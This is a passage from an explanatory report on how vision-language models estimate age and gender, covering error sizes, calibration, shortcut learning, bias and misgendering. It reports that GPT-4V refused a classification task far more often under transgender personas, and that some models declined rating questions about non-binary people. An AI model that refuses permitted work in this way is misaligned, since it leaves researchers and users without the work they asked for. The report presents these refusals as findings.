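Repeated answers also distort counts of people. The six age groups in the first dataset each made up about 17% of the sample, but only 2% of Qwen's answers were 70 or over, and 36% were in the thirties. A social scientist who used Qwen to describe an audience would conclude that the audience contained hardly any old people. Even a two-year error can put someone in the wrong decade, as when the answer for a 28-year-old is 30.

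Gemini's most common answers on the first dataset were 26, 43, 54 and 67, so a model can repeat the same ages without rounding. The other models' round answers don't seem to come from a general tendency to pick round numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) describes tests in which language models picked numbers freely. Models trained to follow instructions avoided multiples of ten, and almost never chose one when the range went up to 100, while models without that training did not avoid them. The round ages more likely come from the way people write about age.

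### Why the guesses drift toward the middle

Part of the clustering at round ages probably comes from how the tests choose an answer. Elobaid set the temperature to zero, so the models gave their most probable answer. Suppose that, for one face, a model gives a probability of 0.20 to age 30, 0.10 to each age from 31 to 34, 0.16 to 35 and 0.08 to each age from 36 to 38. The probability-weighted average is 33.5, but the model answers 30. It will also answer 30 for every face with similar probabilities, so even if the model only mildly prefers 30, that age can make up 68% of its answers.

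The pull toward the middle, which SwinAge also shows, has a different cause. When a face could belong to people of several ages, the safest guess is the one that was most often right in the training data. Suppose a man's face fits 62 and 74 equally well, and the training data contained three times as many 62-year-olds as 74-year-olds. The odds are three to one that he is 62, and the weighted average of the two ages is 65. Guessing either 62 or 65 is far too low for the men who are 74.

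This would explain why age estimates are worst for the oldest and youngest people. Ren and colleagues found that the best VLMs had an MAE of under three years for people aged 20 to 34, but five to ten years for children under five and people over 65. They attribute the difference to how often each age appears online, although they did not examine the models' training data. The ages in the pictures that Foitos and colleagues used for training are also concentrated between 20 and 40.

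Uneven data doesn't explain everything. In the second Casual Conversations dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on people in their thirties, with 40% correct. Its most common answer for that group was 28, which is too young, whereas in the first dataset it was 43, which is too old.

VLMs also avoid extremes on tasks unrelated to age. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to score clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. Although the test contained almost equal numbers of drawings at each score, the models tended to give the worst drawings a 1 instead of a 0 and the best a 4 instead of a 5. Rewording the prompt didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples that covered the whole scale. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks fully on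 such drawings, and the spread of those networks' scores was much closer to that of the real scores.

A model's activations may contain better information about age than its answer does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, asked four VLMs to sort the faces in Adience into eight age groups by replying with a single digit. The models chose the right group for 45% to 58% of the faces. Li and colleagues then used labelled Adience pictures to train a small add-on that reads the age group from the activations and adjusts the probabilities of the digits before the model replies. Accuracy rose to between 76% and 81% with no change to the models, though some of the gain may come from the add-on learning how Adience divides people into groups.

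Reading a model's probabilities without such training can produce large errors. In *Investigating Vision-Language Models Biometric Capabilities via Sequence-Based Predictions*, Donida Labati, Ferrara and colleagues calculated the probability Gemma 3 gave to each age from 1 to 101 and took the most probable age as the estimate. The MAE on AgeDB was between 12 and 21 years, depending on the size of the model, and the smallest model had the largest error. Imgrund and colleagues got an MAE of 8.48 years from that smallest version on a sample of AgeDB just by asking it for the age.

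### How wide a range needs to be

The width of a range should depend on how large the errors usually are. If a model has an MAE of 5 years and its errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 1.25 × 5, or about 6.3 years. When this model estimates an age of 30, a range from 25 to 35 extends 0.8 standard deviations either side of the estimate and would contain the true age about 57% of the time. To contain it 90% of the time, the range has to extend 1.645 standard deviations, or 10.3 years, either side.

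| Range around an estimate of 30 | Chance that it contains the true age |
|---|---|
| 26 to 34 | About 50% |
| 25 to 35 | 57% |
| 22 to 38 | 80% |
| 20 to 40 | About 90% |
| 18 to 42 | 95% |

An answer of "late twenties to mid-thirties", read as 27 to 35, would contain the true age slightly less than half the time. For a ten-year range to contain it 90% of the time, the mean absolute error (MAE) would have to be about 2.4 years.

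Real errors don't follow the bell curve exactly. Sajib and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an MAE of 4.93 years on UTKFace, with 66% of its estimates within five years. The formula predicts 58% at that MAE. Part of the gap arises because they counted in whole years, so a range from 25 to 35 covers eleven ages. GPT-4o also made more small errors and more very large ones than a bell curve predicts. Its root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 6.88 years instead of the expected 6.2. Narrow ranges may therefore contain the true age somewhat more often than the table suggests, and very wide ones somewhat less often. Imgrund and colleagues found that the errors of some VLMs on FG-NET have two peaks.

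The right width also depends on who is in the picture. The best VLMs have an MAE below 3 years for people aged 20 to 34, and with an MAE of 3 years, a range of five years either way would contain the true age 82% of the time. For people over 65, an MAE of 8 years is typical, and the same range would contain the true age only 38% of the time.

### Whether the ranges are as reliable as they sound

A model's age ranges are calibrated if they contain the person's true age as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, about 900 of 1,000 ranges given with 90% confidence should contain the true age. Calibration is not enough, because a range from 0 to 120 is always right but useless. A good range is calibrated and as narrow as possible.

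Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the age ranges that VLMs give are calibrated. The closest evidence on VLMs is *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), which tested a range of commercial and open models on questions about images and text. The models' stated confidence in their answers was persistently miscalibrated, though models that reason with images did notably better.

Tests of numerical ranges have used text questions, and in all of them the ranges were too narrow:

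| Test | Task | Confidence claimed | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FermiEval, 2025 | Rough estimates of quantities | 99% | 65% on average |
| QuantSightBench, 2026 | Forecasts of quantities | 90% | 79.1% for the best model |
| CausalDS, 2026 | Estimates of cause and effect from data | 95% | 39% over twelve models |

The first row comes from *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), and the others from *QuantSightBench* (2026) and *CausalDS* (2026). The 39% is probably a poor guide to age ranges, because a model that chooses the wrong analysis can be far off. But models are overconfident across such different tasks that their age ranges are probably too narrow as well.

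Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of measuring a language model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model calculated for its possible answers were the best calibrated. Confidence expressed in words was worse, and confidence stated as a number was the worst. If this also holds for pictures, "I'm 90% sure she is between 25 and 35" would deserve less trust than "she is probably around 30".

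Specialised estimators can also give inaccurate estimates of their own uncertainty. Foitos and colleagues trained estimators to output a standard deviation with each age, then tested them on UTKFace, a dataset not used in training. The MAE of two versions doubled from about 8 years to about 16, while their uncertainty hardly changed. A third version's MAE tripled to 30 years and its uncertainty fell. An estimator's uncertainty ought to rise a lot when its error doubles, though Foitos and colleagues take the results as a sign that the uncertainty estimates generalise to new pictures.

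Developers can fix much of this by setting the width of the range from the system's past errors. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (2026) describes this method, called conformal prediction, for a system that estimates age from collarbone scans. The developer runs the system on people of known age and records the size of each error. If 90% of the errors are nine years or less, the system reports each new estimate plus or minus nine years. Epstein and colleagues used a version of this method to raise the share of true ages that fell within their models' 99% ranges to 99%.

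The method works only if new users resemble the people in the test group, and it guarantees the 90% only on average. A range of fixed width will be too wide for people in their twenties and too narrow for people in their seventies. A developer can reduce this problem by calculating a separate width for each band of estimated ages, but this requires many more people of known age.

### When software needs one number

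Many programs can't use a phrase like "late teens to early twenties" and need a single age. The simplest conversion is to take the midpoint, but this discards the uncertainty. Ranges of 16 to 22 and 18 to 20 both become 19, although the person in the first case could be a minor. Even the full range doesn't show which ages within it are most likely, or whether the true age would fall within it half the time or nine times in ten.

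Forcing the model to give a single number has the same drawback. When a prompt demands a best guess, as Sajib and colleagues' prompt did, a confident estimate of 30 looks the same as a wild guess of 30. Developers can recover some of the missing information about confidence by asking for the most likely age and the two ends of a 90% range as separate numbers, then correcting the range's width with conformal prediction.

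The number the program should use depends on the decision. The midpoint is reasonable for estimating the average age of a crowd, where errors in both directions partly cancel out. The lower end is safer when treating a child as an adult would do more harm than the reverse. European protocols for estimating age in legal cases recommend such a minimum age, which is why the collarbone system reports a range. For an estimate of 24 with a range of nine years either way, the minimum would be 15.

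## How gender is read from face, hair and clothing

A gender estimate is usually either right or wrong, because the prompt allows only two answers, whereas errors in age estimates vary in size. Elobaid asked each model to pick from a list of permitted answers and state its confidence. The four models answered for every picture. Seven of their eight scores on the two Casual Conversations datasets were between 94.4% and 98.8%. The other was Phi-4 Multimodal's 48.8% on the second dataset, about what guessing would give, though it scored 95.4% on the first.

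These scores measure how often a model agrees with a label that also has only two values. Suppose a test includes 1,000 people, ten of whom are non-binary, meaning not exclusively men or women. A model restricted to "male" and "female" will be wrong about all ten but can still score 99%. Most test sets leave non-binary people out, so these errors don't lower the score at all.

The two-way choice also forces a guess when a picture shows little evidence of gender. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes an AI judge that decided whether pictures from image generators showed a man, and agreed with human labels 96% of the time. Most disagreements were over ambiguous pictures, such as one with an obscured face, where the human was more willing to guess. If both answers are equally common, random answers would agree half the time, and Cohen's kappa,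 which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92.

### Which features count

Men's and women's faces differ on average in the shape of the lips, jaw, eyes and cheeks. Most of these differences appear at puberty, so a small child's face gives little evidence of gender. *Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes a typical gender classifier, which finds, crops and encodes the face, much as a specialised age estimator does, and then chooses a label. The crop removes the neck and background, but hairstyle still strongly affects the result, even in systems designed to analyse only the face.

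Researchers can test which features matter by changing one and leaving the rest of the picture alone. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) describes such edits, tested on the classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on FairFace. Adding make-up to one face barely changed the result. When the hair was shortened, the classifier answered "male" with moderate confidence, even with make-up on. Longer hair moved the result for another face towards "female", and removing most of a man's facial hair changed the answer to "female". These edits covered only a few faces, but they suggest that this classifier relied mainly on hair length and facial hair.

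A larger experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They edited faces and measured how a classifier's errors changed. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) reports that they found hair length, facial hair and age affected the errors, but skin colour did not.

It is hard to edit only one feature of a face image. In the 2021 tests on the FairFace classifier, adding make-up to one face moved the result towards "male", but the same edit also brightened the lighting. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) notes that the image-editing networks of the time were trained on celebrity pictures and tended to change several attributes at once. The paper therefore changes skin type with mathematical rules that shift colours and leave the shape of the face unchanged.

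The image encoders that VLMs use also link clothing and accessories to gender. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) examined CLIP, a widely used network trained to match pictures with captions. Some of the features that responded mainly to pictures rather than text were linked to women, including ones for backless skirts and hair accessories.

Researchers have also done the reverse. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), they edited the faces in real photographs to represent ten combinations of race and gender, keeping the clothing, body, pose and background the same. This can put a woman's face on a man's body, but the differences between genders persisted when they looked only at the pictures where face and body matched. The experiment measured social bias in the models' answers, so it doesn't show how much weight a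 VLM gives to the face when face and clothes disagree.

### How a classifier learns hair colour instead of gender

A network trained on labelled pictures learns whatever helps predict the label, including features that only happen to be correlated with it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In CelebA, the collection of celebrity pictures that Imgrund and colleagues used, blond hair is strongly correlated with being a woman. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* points out that a gender classifier trained on CelebA therefore uses hair colour as a shortcut.

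Hair color can outweigh the face in a classifier's decision. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 24% of the women in a training set are blond and 1.2% of the men. Blond hair is then 20 times as common among the women, so a classifier that treats hair and face as separate evidence will multiply the odds that a blond person is a woman by 20. If a blond man's face alone gives odds of ten to one that he is a man, the classifier will put the odds at two to one that he is a woman.

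Testing on the same collection would hardly reveal the problem, because so few of the men in it are blond. The classifier would make more errors in a country like Sweden, where many men are blond. Hair colour is a weak clue to gender there, but the classifier would still multiply the odds that a blond person is a woman by 20.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the system is supposed to estimate. Hair length, make-up and clothing are part of gender presentation, but they are only correlated with sex and gender identity. A system that uses them to estimate sex or gender identity is more likely to misclassify a short-haired woman, however well it reads her presentation.

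### Pictures that show no gender

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested what VLMs do when a picture doesn't show whether someone is a man or a woman. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing a worker whose face was missing or hidden, and a human reviewer discarded any picture with a visible sign of gender. They then gave four openly available VLMs two requests.

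When asked to describe what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA 1.6 sometimes did, and it usually chose male, including for 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners.

The other question was "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows how often each model answered "male" for ten of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA 1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
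|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
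| Make-up artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The models mostly answered "male", even for occupations where the great majority of workers are women. Make-up artist was the only occupation for which all four models mostly answered "female". When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to reason in writing about a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but still answered "male".

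A general tendency to answer "male" doesn't explain all the results, since Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 37% of the pilots but only 12% of the hairdressers. The pictures may contain cues that the person checking them missed, such as build or posture. If the image generator usually draws faceless people with a man's build, some of the "male" answers may be reasonable. Marin-Llobet and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses, but they used only about ten of each.

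### The female association inside the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations lean the same way as their answers. They made two word lists of equal length, one female (such as "woman", "mother" and "she") and one male. They converted each image token's activation into the form the model uses for text and found the 20 listed words closest to it. Each female word counted as +1 and each male word as −1, and the token's score was the average. A token with 14 female words and six male words would therefore score (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. The score for a whole picture was the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores, and they calculated it at many layers, from the start of the network to the end.

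For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male throughout the network. For nurses and make-up artists, it leaned female throughout, though less at the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean weakened sharply in the last layers and in some cases reversed. For these three occupations, most of the four models' combined answers were "male". The researchers found no occupation where the score leaned male but most answers were "female".

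They then tested whether the female association affects the answers. In Qwen2-VL, they removed the direction in the activations that separates female words from male ones, at the middle layer where the association peaked. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at zero for firefighters. For three occupations that models usually read as male, adding a female direction at the middle layers raised the share from about 22% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. These tests used only 20 or 30 pictures per occupation, but the effects were large.

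Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret the drop in the last layers as the model suppressing a female representation. Another possibility is that the score partly reflects the setting, such as the flowers around a florist, and that the last layers give more weight to the person. In the researchers' checks, ten pictures without people scored close to zero, which is some evidence against this explanation.

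Qwen2-VL showed a weaker version of the pattern before it was trained to be polite and helpful, so that training doesn't seem to be the main source. The pattern also seems to depend on the input including a picture. When the model was given only the word "nurse" or "florist", its association of the word with women grew stronger towards the end of the network.

The same researchers tested the effect of colour by changing only one item of clothing. A pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's male score, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female score compared with blue ones. These are changes in Qwen2-VL's activations, not its answers, but they can still matter because some search and ranking software uses activations directly. In a preliminary test, 70% to 80% of the pictures whose activations were closest to those of a faceless florist or preschool teacher showed women, even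 though the models usually answered "male". However, the women in that small comparison set were all in indoor service settings, so the software may have matched the scenes rather than the people's gender.

### Where gender enters the answer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, looked for the layers where information about gender most affects a VLM's answer. They changed the gender in the question but not the picture. For a photograph of a female nurse, they might ask "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and then the same question with "male". They measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" each time, and called the difference between the two results the total effect.

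To see how much of that difference depends on a particular layer, they recorded the layer's activations during the question with the correct gender. They then ran the question with the wrong gender, replacing that layer's activations with a mixture of 40% recorded and 60% new ones. If this changed the answer a lot, the layer was important. They tested eight models this way, with 500 pictures from each of two collections.

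In the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model, tested on the FACET dataset, replacing activations in the first language layer accounted for 33% of the total effect, compared with 59% for a middle layer and 65% for the last. Replacing one layer also affects the layers after it, so these percentages do not add up to 100%. In the larger LLaVA 1.5 model, the last layer accounted for 111% because the rest of the network shifted the answer in the opposite direction.

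The results for the image layers are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that these layers accounted for about 34% or 35% of the total effect in the smaller LLaVA 1.5, with almost no change from layer to layer. But LLaVA's image encoder processes only the picture, not the question, so its activations should be the same whichever gender the question mentions, and replacing them should change nothing.

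The results also depend on how the question is worded. In InstructBLIP, an older VLM, the image layers had almost no effect when the question mentioned an occupation but had the largest effect when it didn't.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their method could identify which layers to change to reduce bias. They weakened six layers of LLaVA 1.5, one at a time, and measured how much a bias score changed. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect in the main experiment changed the score by only 0.003, while weakening two image layers with much smaller effects changed it by 0.16 and 0.18. Across the six layers, the effect in the main experiment correlated only weakly with the change in the score (0.33). Even the large changes may not be improvements, because a model with a weakened image encoder may detect less in the image and answer "no" more often.

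### The objection to gender recognition itself

Some researchers object to automatic gender recognition even when its output matches the labels. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, argues that it relies on a traditional idea of gender in which there are only two genders, a person's gender never changes, and gender shows in the body. This idea excludes transgender (trans) people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and non-binary people in particular.

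Keyes examined 58 papers on gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences, and recorded which of these assumptions each one made. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Among papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical. Keyes also looked at 12 papers by researchers who used gender recognition software to study people, for example on social media, and found that none discussed these problems.

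VLMs make two of these assumptions less often than the older classifiers did. VLMs can answer in any words, so only the prompt can restrict them to two genders, and a user can correct them in conversation. They still have to rely on appearance, because a photograph contains nothing else. Keyes cites research showing that people also judge gender partly from posture, dress and voice, then justify the judgement by physical features.

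Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 trans people by phone, including three who worked in technology. Nearly all their views of gender recognition software were negative. The interviewees doubted that it could recognise something as subjective as their gender, and worried about privacy and misgendering (being treated as the wrong gender). Several said that technology, especially the internet, gave them more control over how others saw them. One said he angled his jaw in photographs to look more masculine. Software that infers gender from people's pictures without asking them could take away some of that control.

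The researchers found their thirteen volunteers through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres, so the study can't show how common these views are. But misgendering is clearly common. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a survey in which 59% of non-binary people said they were misgendered every day, as did 25% of trans people who identify as men or women. They also cite research linking misgendering to depression and worse mental health.

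### Errors on trans and non-binary people

In the best-known measurement of these errors, from 2019, Scheuerman and colleagues tested the face-analysis services of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on pictures people had posted under gender hashtags. The table shows the share of pictures each service labelled correctly, as reported by Quaresmini and Zanotti.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
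|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

On average, the services misgendered about one in eight trans women and three in ten trans men. They misgendered every non-binary person because they had no non-binary label. The gap is much wider than the one between women and men in general, although averages like these can hide high error rates for darker-skinned women, as the *Gender Shades* audit found a year earlier. People who post under such hashtags may also differ from other trans people.

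Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the VLMs people use today. One reason is a lack of pictures of non-binary people. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that the datasets that include them aren't publicly available, mainly for privacy reasons, since researchers usually collected the data from social networks without consent. For one early dataset, which is no longer available, researchers collected videos that trans people had posted of themselves, without telling them. A fair test would need volunteers who state their own gender, as in the first Casual Conversations dataset, but with many more non-binary people.

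*Refusal as Silence* (2024) describes tests in which GPT-4V, then OpenAI's main VLM, had to classify the people in 630 pictures as male or female while the prompt gave it different personas. It refused far more often with transgender personas, declining at least 202 of the pictures (32%) with each one. Merely mentioning trans identity in the prompt made the model less likely to do the task, though the tests don't show how accurate it was on pictures of trans people.

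### When apparent gender is enough

Defenders of gender recognition can reply that some uses need only gender presentation, such as checking whether an image generator draws too many male doctors. The people in those pictures don't exist, so they have no gender identity for the software to get wrong. A study of how advertisements portray women also needs only presentation, because it is about how the pictures look to viewers.

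The case for inferring gender is weaker when the result decides something for a real person. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports that some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount on International Women's Day. A machine that classified a trans woman as a man would have denied her the discount. Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that nobody should use gender recognition to decide who gets access to a service or benefit.

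Giggle, an app for women in Australia, used software to judge the gender of new members from their pictures. It accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but a few months later a person reviewed her picture, classified her as a man and blocked her account. Tickle sued the company in 2022. The software had made the judgement she agreed with, so replacing it with a human reviewer would not have protected her.

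### More options, or a chance to correct the answer

Developers can add gender options to the prompt, but this has limited benefit. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes using the VLM InternVL2 to label people in generated pictures as female, male or unclear. When the researchers added "nonbinary" as a fourth option, the model chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. Non-binary people don't share a particular look, so a model has no visual basis for the label and probably relies on stereotypes when it does use it.

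The label "unclear" is more useful. The researchers set aside 302,829 pictures in which InternVL2 found no one whose gender was clear. They inspected a sample to see whether the group included non-binary people, but found that the people were too small, blurred or covered for anyone to tell their gender, or that the pictures showed infants, body parts or non-human creatures.

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the software's guess of their gender. Their system shows its guess and gives the user five seconds to change it to "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The user's answer is final. If the user does nothing, the guess stands, which is a weakness because some people will miss the message or not want to reply. They also raise the objection that an app that can ask people to check a guess could just ask them their gender. Asking is simpler and more accurate, so the correction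 step makes most sense where a service already guesses gender and will keep doing so.

### Describing hair and clothes instead

Guidelines on image descriptions often suggest describing what is visible, such as "a person with short hair and a defined jawline", instead of calling someone a man or a woman. Many vision-language models now do this by default. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested whether readers find such descriptions neutral. They collected 316 phrases about appearance from language models, novels and people describing pictures, then asked 304 people in the US to rate from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to use a phrase about a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Each participant rated any given phrase for only one of the three.

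People rated 53% of the phrases significantly higher for one gender than for the others. Readers can therefore learn much the same from a phrase like "a chiseled jawline" as from "a man". Among phrases that participants had written while looking at pictures, the more strongly people linked a phrase with women, the less they linked it with men (a correlation of −0.61). Among phrases from novels, the correlation was slightly positive. Image descriptions are probably more like the phrases written from pictures.

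The other 47% of the phrases may not be neutral, since each had only about 17 ratings per gender, too few to detect small differences. But participants rated the phrases without context and judged what other people might say, so they may have reported stereotypes they don't hold.

Describing appearance still has the advantage of leaving the conclusion to the reader, without stating as fact something the model can't know. But a blind person using a VLM to describe a photograph may prefer to be told "a woman". A list of features takes longer to hear and may lead to the same conclusion.

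Language models make similar associations, though less strongly. Wan and colleagues put the same questions to 16 models, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings matched people's most closely, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models gave fewer extreme ratings than people did. Some models declined to answer, mostly when asked about non-binary people, replying for example that non-binary people can have any eye shape. They rarely made that objection when asked about women or men, though it is equally true of them.

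## Age and gender from the body and the surroundings

In many photographs the person has turned away, wears a mask or stands so far off that the face is only a few pixels wide. The body, clothes and setting can still give clues to age and gender.

### What remains without a face

Head-to-body proportion is a convenient cue for recognizing children because it doesn't depend on the distance to the camera. A newborn's head is about a quarter of its body length, while an adult's is between a seventh and an eighth of their height. The proportion changes little after the late teens, so it can't distinguish a 20-year-old from a 40-year-old.

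Height is harder to judge because a person's height in pixels is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a child nearby can look as tall as an adult further away. An object of known size at the same distance as the person gives the scale. If a girl stands beside a 200 cm door and reaches three quarters of the way up it, she is about 150 cm tall, which is typical of a 12-year-old. If she were halfway between the camera and the door, the same picture would mean she was about 75 cm tall, which is typical of a one-year-old.

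Build and posture matter more after puberty, when shoulders or hips broaden, and again in old age, when many people stoop. Build, hair and clothes are also the main evidence of gender in a picture taken from behind.

Surroundings can indicate age more precisely than the body can. A school uniform suggests an age between about 5 and 18, and a birthday cake with a "9" on it gives an exact age. But the cake may be for someone other than the person pictured, and a person in a classroom may be a teacher.

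### How MiVOLO combines face and body

MiVOLO, the specialised estimator that takes separate crops of the face and body, first uses a detector to find every face and person in the picture. An algorithm then pairs faces with bodies by looking for the best overall match. If a face or body has no match, MiVOLO processes it alone and leaves the other input blank.

Body crops need more cleaning than face crops because they often include parts of other people. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh cut out any detected object that overlaps the body, trim what is left, and discard the crop if too little remains.

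MiVOLO divides each crop into 784 small squares and describes each square with 192 numbers. It then uses cross-attention, a calculation that lets each square of one crop draw on all the squares of the other. For a square on the cheek, say, the network gives each of the 784 body squares a weight according to how relevant it is. The weights add up to 1, and the cheek square receives a weighted average of the body information:

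information added = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₇₈₄v₇₈₄

Here v₁ is the information from the first body square and w₁ is its weight. The body squares take information from the face in the same way. MiVOLO then joins the two sets of descriptions, giving 384 numbers per position, and a small network compresses them back to 192. The rest of the system processes only this combined description, so the second crop adds little computation. MiVOLO has 27.4 million parameters, compared with 25.8 million for the version that uses only faces.

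Kuprashevich and Tolstykh also trained the network to handle missing inputs. They started from a network already trained on faces, then blanked out the face in half of the training examples that had a usable body crop, and the body in a tenth of all examples. Otherwise the network would probably have learned to rely on the face and make little use of the body.

### What the face is worth

The table shows how accurate MiVOLO was with each input. IMDB-clean is a corrected set of celebrity pictures.

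| Test set | MAE, face only | MAE, body only | MAE, both | Gender, face only | Gender, body only | Gender, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAGENDA | 4.09 | 7.41 | 3.99 | 96.7% | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| IMDB-clean | 4.15 | 6.66 | 4.09 | 99.5% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| UTKFace | 3.86 | 4.62 | 3.70 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

When the face was visible, adding information from the body cut the mean absolute error (MAE) in age by only 0.06 to 0.16 years, or two months at most. Removing the face raised the error by 86% on LAGENDA. The increase was much smaller on UTKFace, probably because the test pictures there showed only people aged 21 to 60, which limits how wrong a guess can be. The body is therefore useful mainly when the face can't be seen.

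The body-only figures somewhat overstate accuracy because Kuprashevich and Tolstykh left out pictures whose body crops failed their cleaning rules, which removed 16% of IMDB-clean and 11% of LAGENDA. They point out that MiVOLO's body-only error on IMDB-clean, 6.66 years, was still lower than the 7.22 years their online workers averaged on pictures from the same collection, but the workers' pictures were not filtered this way.

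For the improved MiVOLO of 2024, Kuprashevich and colleagues used larger crops, more training pictures and heavy blurring of faces during training. The body-only MAE on LAGENDA fell from 7.41 years to 6.16, a bigger improvement than with face and body together. They made these changes together, so it is unclear how much the blurring helped.

They also removed the faces from their sample of 3,062 LAGENDA pictures and tested VLMs on what was left:

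| Model | MAE, whole person | MAE, no face | Gender, whole person | Gender, no face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.07 | 5.73 | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| Improved MiVOLO | 4.33 | 7.19 | 97.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4V | 4.66 | 7.82 | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.20 | 9.58 | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 7.59 | 18.44 | 99.4% | 94.9% |

Without the face, GPT-4o's age error rose by 1.7 years and MiVOLO's by 2.9, although MiVOLO's developers had designed it to cope with missing faces. LLaVA 1.5 became almost useless for estimating age. Gender recognition suffered less, but GPT-4V's error rate still rose from 1.6% to 7.0%. Kuprashevich and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's gender mistakes involved men with long hair. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

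### Receiving the whole scene

In that test, the VLMs received a crop around one person, the same view of the body that MiVOLO had. In ordinary use, a VLM receives the entire photograph without a detector or pairing step, so the image tokens for the cake, the banner and the child all reach the language model along with the question. The model can then combine nine candles with a child's build, or read "Class of 2026" on a sign, without being trained to look for cakes or signs. MiVOLO's crops remove most of this information.

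Showing a model the whole body instead of only the face seems to help on some datasets. Kuprashevich and colleagues trained the VLM ShareGPT4V on whole-body crops and, separately, on face crops. On LAGENDA, the body version had a mean absolute error of 3.87 years for age, against 4.32 for the face version, and was more accurate on gender (99.5% against 97.6%). On Adience, a collection of face pictures, the face version was slightly better. Neither test measured the effect of surroundings, such as a classroom or a cake.

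Using the whole scene also has disadvantages. LLaVA 1.5 works with pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, so a person who takes up a tenth of the width is only about 34 pixels wide. Some VLMs reduce this problem by splitting large pictures into tiles. A VLM may also connect a clue to the wrong person. For example, the "9" on a cake may lower its age estimate for the older sister carrying it.

### Meta's scans of posted photos

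The largest known use of these cues is on Facebook and Instagram, which require users to be at least 13. On 5 May 2026, Meta announced that its AI now scans photos and videos for visual signs that a user is under 13 (*New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*). The original post gave "height or bone structure" as examples, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s AI will scan height and bone structure to detect under-13 users* (2026). Days before the announcement, the European Commission had preliminarily found that Meta was not adequately enforcing its minimum age.

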